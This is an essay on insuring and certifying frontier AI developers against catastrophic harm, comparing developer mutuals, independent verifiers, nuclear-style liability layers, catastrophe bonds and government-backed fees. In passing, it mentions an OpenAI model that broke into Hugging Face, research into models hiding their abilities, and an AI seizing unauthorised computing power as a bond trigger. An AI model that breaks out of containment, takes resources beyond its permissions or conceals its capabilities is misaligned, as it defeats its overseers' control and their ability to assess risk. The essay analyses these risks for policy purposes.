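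A mutual of five AI developers would be unusual, however, because leading developers compete on every release, while doctors in a mutual mostly don't compete to be first with a new treatment. If three of the five wanted to drop a precaution that slowed them down, nobody outside the mutual would insist on keeping it, except perhaps the mutual's rating agency. Members might also refuse to show rivals their unreleased models.

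Whichever insurer emerged would almost certainly have a monopoly, which Trout wants for reasons that apply to catastrophic risk in general. The mandate would not apply to small developers until they reached the frontier. A sixth developer to get there would have to buy cover from an insurer owned by its five competitors, which could charge it a high price or delay its application. The law would need to give newcomers a right to join on equal terms. Trout suggests required coverage limits could also grow with a developer's activity, so that a smaller one would not need the full $2 billion at once.

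### Three objections

Schwarcz and Wolff, drawing on cyber insurance, doubt that insurers can tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout agrees that this will be hard but argues that a government agency would struggle too, since most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. He adds that insurers can require a safeguard without knowing exactly how much it reduces risk. For example, they could refuse to cover an AI agent that lacks certain defences against malicious instructions. But an insurer still has to choose which safeguards to require, and a bad choice would bind every frontier developer.

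Another worry is that insurers would lobby to limit their policyholders' liability. Trout points out that lawyers for injured people balance insurers' lawyers within American bar associations, and that courts in many places award more when they know a defendant has insurance. He also cites a study of changes to American injury law in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence. But his evidence on bar associations dates from 1963, and none of his evidence concerns a mutual owned by some of the world's most valuable companies. Such a mutual could lobby with far more money than an ordinary liability insurer.

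Effective private rules might also give governments less reason to build their own expertise. Trout takes this concern seriously and says it needs its own paper. He argues that public and private rules sometimes support each other, because companies regulate themselves better when they fear government intervention and because legislators can copy private rules that have worked. His argument holds only if the government can intervene. A legislature that mandated insurance and then cut its technical staff would remove the threat that keeps the insurer strict.

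### Certifiers in place of insurers

Rival proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs). The government sets a safety goal and licenses private bodies, which compete to certify that developers meet it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call such arrangements "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a policy writer, developed a version called private governance, and Fathom turned it into model legislation.

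Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than specialists do, and that statutory rules soon go out of date. Fathom stresses that verifiers could keep improving their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work failed in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the federal version, likes the limited role it gives the Commerce Department. An IVO pays nothing to victims, so victims still depend on the developer's assets, above or below any threshold.

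Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would usually choose and pay the body that certifies them. Weil compares these verifiers to credit-rating agencies, as Zeltser did with AIUC. Verifiers would want repeat business, so a developer could look for the most lenient one. Government could punish lax verifiers, but it would need enough expertise to second-guess them, and the reason for using verifiers was that government lacked that expertise.

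Weil would replace IVOs with insurers. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. An insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, but it would lose money if they were wrong. Its policy would cover all of a developer's operations for a year at a time. A new frontier training run, the release of a model's weights or an unexpected new capability would lead to a fresh assessment. Insurers would charge more where the evidence was unclear, so a developer could lower its premium by letting outsiders test its models.

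### Would an insurer stand up to a large client?

Insurers also want repeat business. Suppose an insurer gives a developer $300 million of cover for $24 million a year, spends $8 million a year running the policy and expects a 1% yearly chance of a full payout. Claims would average $3 million a year, leaving the insurer a yearly profit of $13 million. The developer threatens to leave unless the insurer drops a testing requirement. Dropping it would double the chance of a payout to 2%.

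The insurer's profit falls to $10 million if it gives in, but it loses the whole $13 million if it refuses and the developer leaves. It should therefore give in. On these figures, it would have a financial reason to refuse only if the chance of a payout rose by more than about four percentage points. A verifier that owes nothing after a disaster would risk only its reputation and its licence by giving in. Weil is right that the insurer has the better incentive, but here that incentive is too weak to make it refuse.

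The insurer could instead keep the client and charge it $3 million more. The developer would accept if the tests cost more than that. But if the accident would cause $5 billion of harm, doubling its chance adds an average of $50 million of harm a year, and the extra premium is only 6% of that. A competitor may also leave out the extra $3 million to win the client. Insurers' employees who earn bonuses on this year's sales may care little about a payout that probably won't come for decades.

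Weil concedes much of this for extreme catastrophes. When a loss far exceeds what the insurer can pay, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect. These additions weaken his case against IVOs somewhat, because an official or a judge cannot tell whether a risk assessment is false without the expertise he says governments lack.

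He also argues that many precautions against insurable losses, such as protecting models from theft and containing them during tests, reduce the extreme risks too. His example is the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. The argument is plausible for containment, but an insurer has less reason to pay for precautions that matter only in the worst cases, such as research into whether a model is hiding its abilities.

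Both approaches depend on effective tests of AI systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment of AI "an open technical and policy challenge". An insurer that pays for its mistakes has more reason to look for a better test, but it may not find one.

### Where the verification laws stand

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. As introduced, the bill would require an IVO only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent danger of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce,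 who could suspend the model.

The July text partly answers Weil. It requires regulators to write conflict-of-interest rules and to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer ignored it. But the developer still picks the IVO. The bill also makes licensed IVOs immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assess, even if an IVO's carelessness contributed to $10 billion of property damage. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries that result from wilful misconduct, which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence.

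OpenAI supports the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The House referred it to committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as one of three serious frontier AI bills in Congress as of 4 December, along with the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws. The July version of Trahan's bill would have overridden them on catastrophic-risk audits and reporting (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Developers may have auditors before Congress votes, because a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

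California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected developers from injury claims if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. According to Weil, it failed in this year's session. He argues that this kind of protection makes lenient certification more dangerous, because a developer needs only the certificate to be protected and so has less reason to reduce risk in other ways.

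Connecticut has gone furthest, with a law passed in spring 2026 that sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates will help a company in court but will not fully protect it. Small developers that cannot afford a certificate will go without that help, and with at most five IVOs issuing them, certificates may not be cheap. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

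### How nuclear insurance works in layers

Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers covered the first $60 million of harm to the public from a nuclear accident, and the government promised up to $500 million more. From 1975, Congress gradually replaced the government's share with money from plant operators. Operators of large power reactors must contribute, while operators of reactors below 100 megawatts have lighter duties.

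The first layer is now $500 million for each site, which operators buy from the pool American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute, whoever caused it. Since late 2023 the most each can owe has been about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if claims and legal costs exceed the money available. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, a $20 billion accident would divide like this:

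| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | American Nuclear Insurers | $0.5 billion |
| Contributions after the accident | All operators, at $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | All operators, at about $8 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Remainder | Nobody, until Congress acts | $3.75 billion |

The operators' liability ends at the third line. The Act commits Congress to consider how to compensate the remaining victims but sets aside no money for them. An operator owes at most about $25 million per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full second layer would take more than six years unless the government advanced the money. No accident has yet required the second layer. Three Mile Island, the worst in American history, cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer.

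A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant, so it has a strong reason to care how other companies run theirs. Operators act on that interest through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a utility that ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took those warnings to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

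The operators' mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to the institute. It is a weak precedent for a mutual that pays catastrophe victims, because it mainly covers the owners' own losses, including the cost of buying replacement electricity. The contributions that operators owe after an accident are a closer precedent for an AI mutual.

### What carries over to AI

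Trout would copy three features of nuclear law for what he calls critical AI occurrences, meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable, and its liability would be capped. It would also be exclusively liable, so victims could not sue the company that deployed the model. With only one possible defendant, insurers could put all the money they reserve for a disaster behind a single policy instead of reserving some for each company that might be sued.

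Trout argues that a liability cap set well above a developer's assets, together with compulsory insurance, would still increase what victims receive, because bankruptcy already limits what the developer can pay. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful, but the figure is an example and he offers no measurements for it.

The second layer would be hard to reproduce because AI has so few leading developers. If five of them paid $158 million each, they would raise $790 million. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, each would have to pay $3 billion. Weil supports this kind of shared liability because it would make more assets available to pay a court's judgment and give each developer a reason to want its rivals to be careful.

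The payers could also fail together. After an accident at one reactor, the others could probably go on selling electricity and paying their share. But after an AI catastrophe, investors might abandon the whole industry, or the government might order every developer to stop. Developers that had promised $3 billion each would then have little income to pay with. Collecting the money beforehand would be safer but more expensive.

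AI companies differ from power utilities in other ways too. Many utilities have had local monopolies and could recover safety costs through regulator-approved prices, whereas a slower AI developer loses customers. A reactor stays in one place, and investigators can usually tell when it has leaked, but thousands of companies may run copies of one AI model, and criminals may use it without leaving a trace. Every American reactor also needs a government licence, so nuclear insurance has always worked alongside direct regulation.

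### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also seek cover from investors. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI. A developer would set up a separate company, and investors would buy its bonds. The company would keep their money in safe assets while the developer paid the investors a yearly return. If an AI disaster met the conditions set out in the bond, the money would go towards compensation and the investors would lose some or all of it. Because the separate company would already hold the money, the bond would pay even if the disaster ruined the developer.

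The article assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, because the risk is so uncertain:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. That is about the size of the largest policy OpenAI is known to have, and at most 2.5% of a $20 billion loss. According to the article, mandates and investors' growing confidence could raise the total to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

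If the bond pays only after a court awards damages, victims may wait for years. Paying when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a set amount of computing power, would be quicker, but the bond might then pay when nobody had been harmed, or pay nothing after a kind of disaster nobody had listed. A trigger based on industry-wide losses avoids arguments over whose model was at fault, but gives each developer less reason to be careful.

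To reward safety, the proposal ties each developer's payments to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices. The article likens the index to credit ratings, which Weil uses as an example of what goes wrong when the company being assessed pays the assessor. Investors would have their own money at risk and could reject a score they distrusted, but few could test a frontier model themselves.

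Many investors already own shares in AI companies, and an AI disaster would probably hit those shares and the bonds at once, so investors may demand a higher return than they do on hurricane bonds. The article suggests that weak demand would signal that AI is more dangerous than developers assume, but it could equally mean that investors disliked the bonds' payout trigger. The bonds would be of little use to small developers at first, because the early ones would be custom-made for large sponsors. But they could reduce concentration among insurers by bringing in capital from outside the industry.

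### Public money behind private insurance

Governments already cover part of insurers' losses from some risks. After the September 11 attacks, American insurers began to exclude terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses but lets businesses decline it. After a large enough attack, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its yearly premiums for the types of insurance involved, and the government pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in losses would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million. Total payments stop at $100 billion a year.

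Because the deductible depends on premiums, a small insurer can take part without risking more, relative to its size, than a large one. A similar law for AI could therefore keep more insurers in the market. But the government charges nothing in advance for the backstop, so neither insurers nor policyholders pay more if they increase the risk to taxpayers.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover developers directly for disasters too large for insurers, and charge them a mandatory fee for each training run above a threshold of computing power. If experts put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000, for example, the fee might be $100 million. Trout wants the fees to fall when the risk does, unlike the government's early fees for nuclear plants, which depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not reduce them by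 running the plant more safely.

He would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, with a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted earn more. Suppose 40% of experts say that a certain disaster has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance, while the average prediction was that 25% would say so. The main part of the score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

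- Experts who said yes: ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47
- Experts who said no: ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22

People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so those who hold an opinion give higher estimates of how common it is than those who disagree with it. An expert can therefore expect to earn the most by answering honestly, if most others do too.

Developers would still gain from understating their own risk. Trout would therefore ignore a developer's estimate when calculating that developer's fee, though the developer might then exaggerate its competitors' risk. He would also impose fines for collusion and ensure that most of those surveyed were independent. But because the method rewards honesty rather than accuracy, the fee could still be much too low if every expert answered honestly but overlooked the same danger. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

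The fees would help pay for safety research through quadratic financing, which favours projects that several developers support. The total for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets (4 × √1,000,000)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million, whereas a project that receives $4 million from a single developer gets no public money. With only a few developers, two could agree to support each other's projects just to collect the subsidy, so this scheme too would need rules against collusion.

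Small developers would pay nothing while their models stayed below the threshold. Above it, a large fixed fee for each training run would be harder for a new company to afford than for an established one. The government alone would decide which dangers to ask about.

Weil has proposed a different way to make developers pay in advance for disasters too large to compensate. If a developer caused a smaller harm while narrowly avoiding such a disaster, courts could add punitive damages that reflected the disaster it had risked. Trout objects that this might violate the constitutional right to due process, that suitable near misses may be rare, and that juries' estimates would be erratic. Developers might then spend more on lawyers than on safety. A yearly survey would at least give them a price they could plan for.

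### When nobody is left to pay

Each layer of insurance adds a payer with more money than the last. If a developer goes bankrupt, its insurer pays, and if the insurer fails, the state might pay. But the state's money is limited too. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is 160 times the yearly ceiling on payments under the terrorism law. A government could spread part of such a loss over decades by borrowing and taxing, but only if the economy could still support the taxes.

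Compensation also requires courts to decide who is owed money, banks to pay it and living victims to receive it. A disaster that destroyed these would make even an unlimited policy worthless. Trout notes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks. Private insurers would have no financial reason to charge for such a risk, because nobody could make them pay.

A government could still act beforehand by including the risk of human extinction in a training fee, even though it could never pay the claim. The fee would then be purely a tax on that risk. Officials would have to choose a probability of extinction and a value for everything that would be lost. A fee higher than any developer could pay would have the same effect as a ban.
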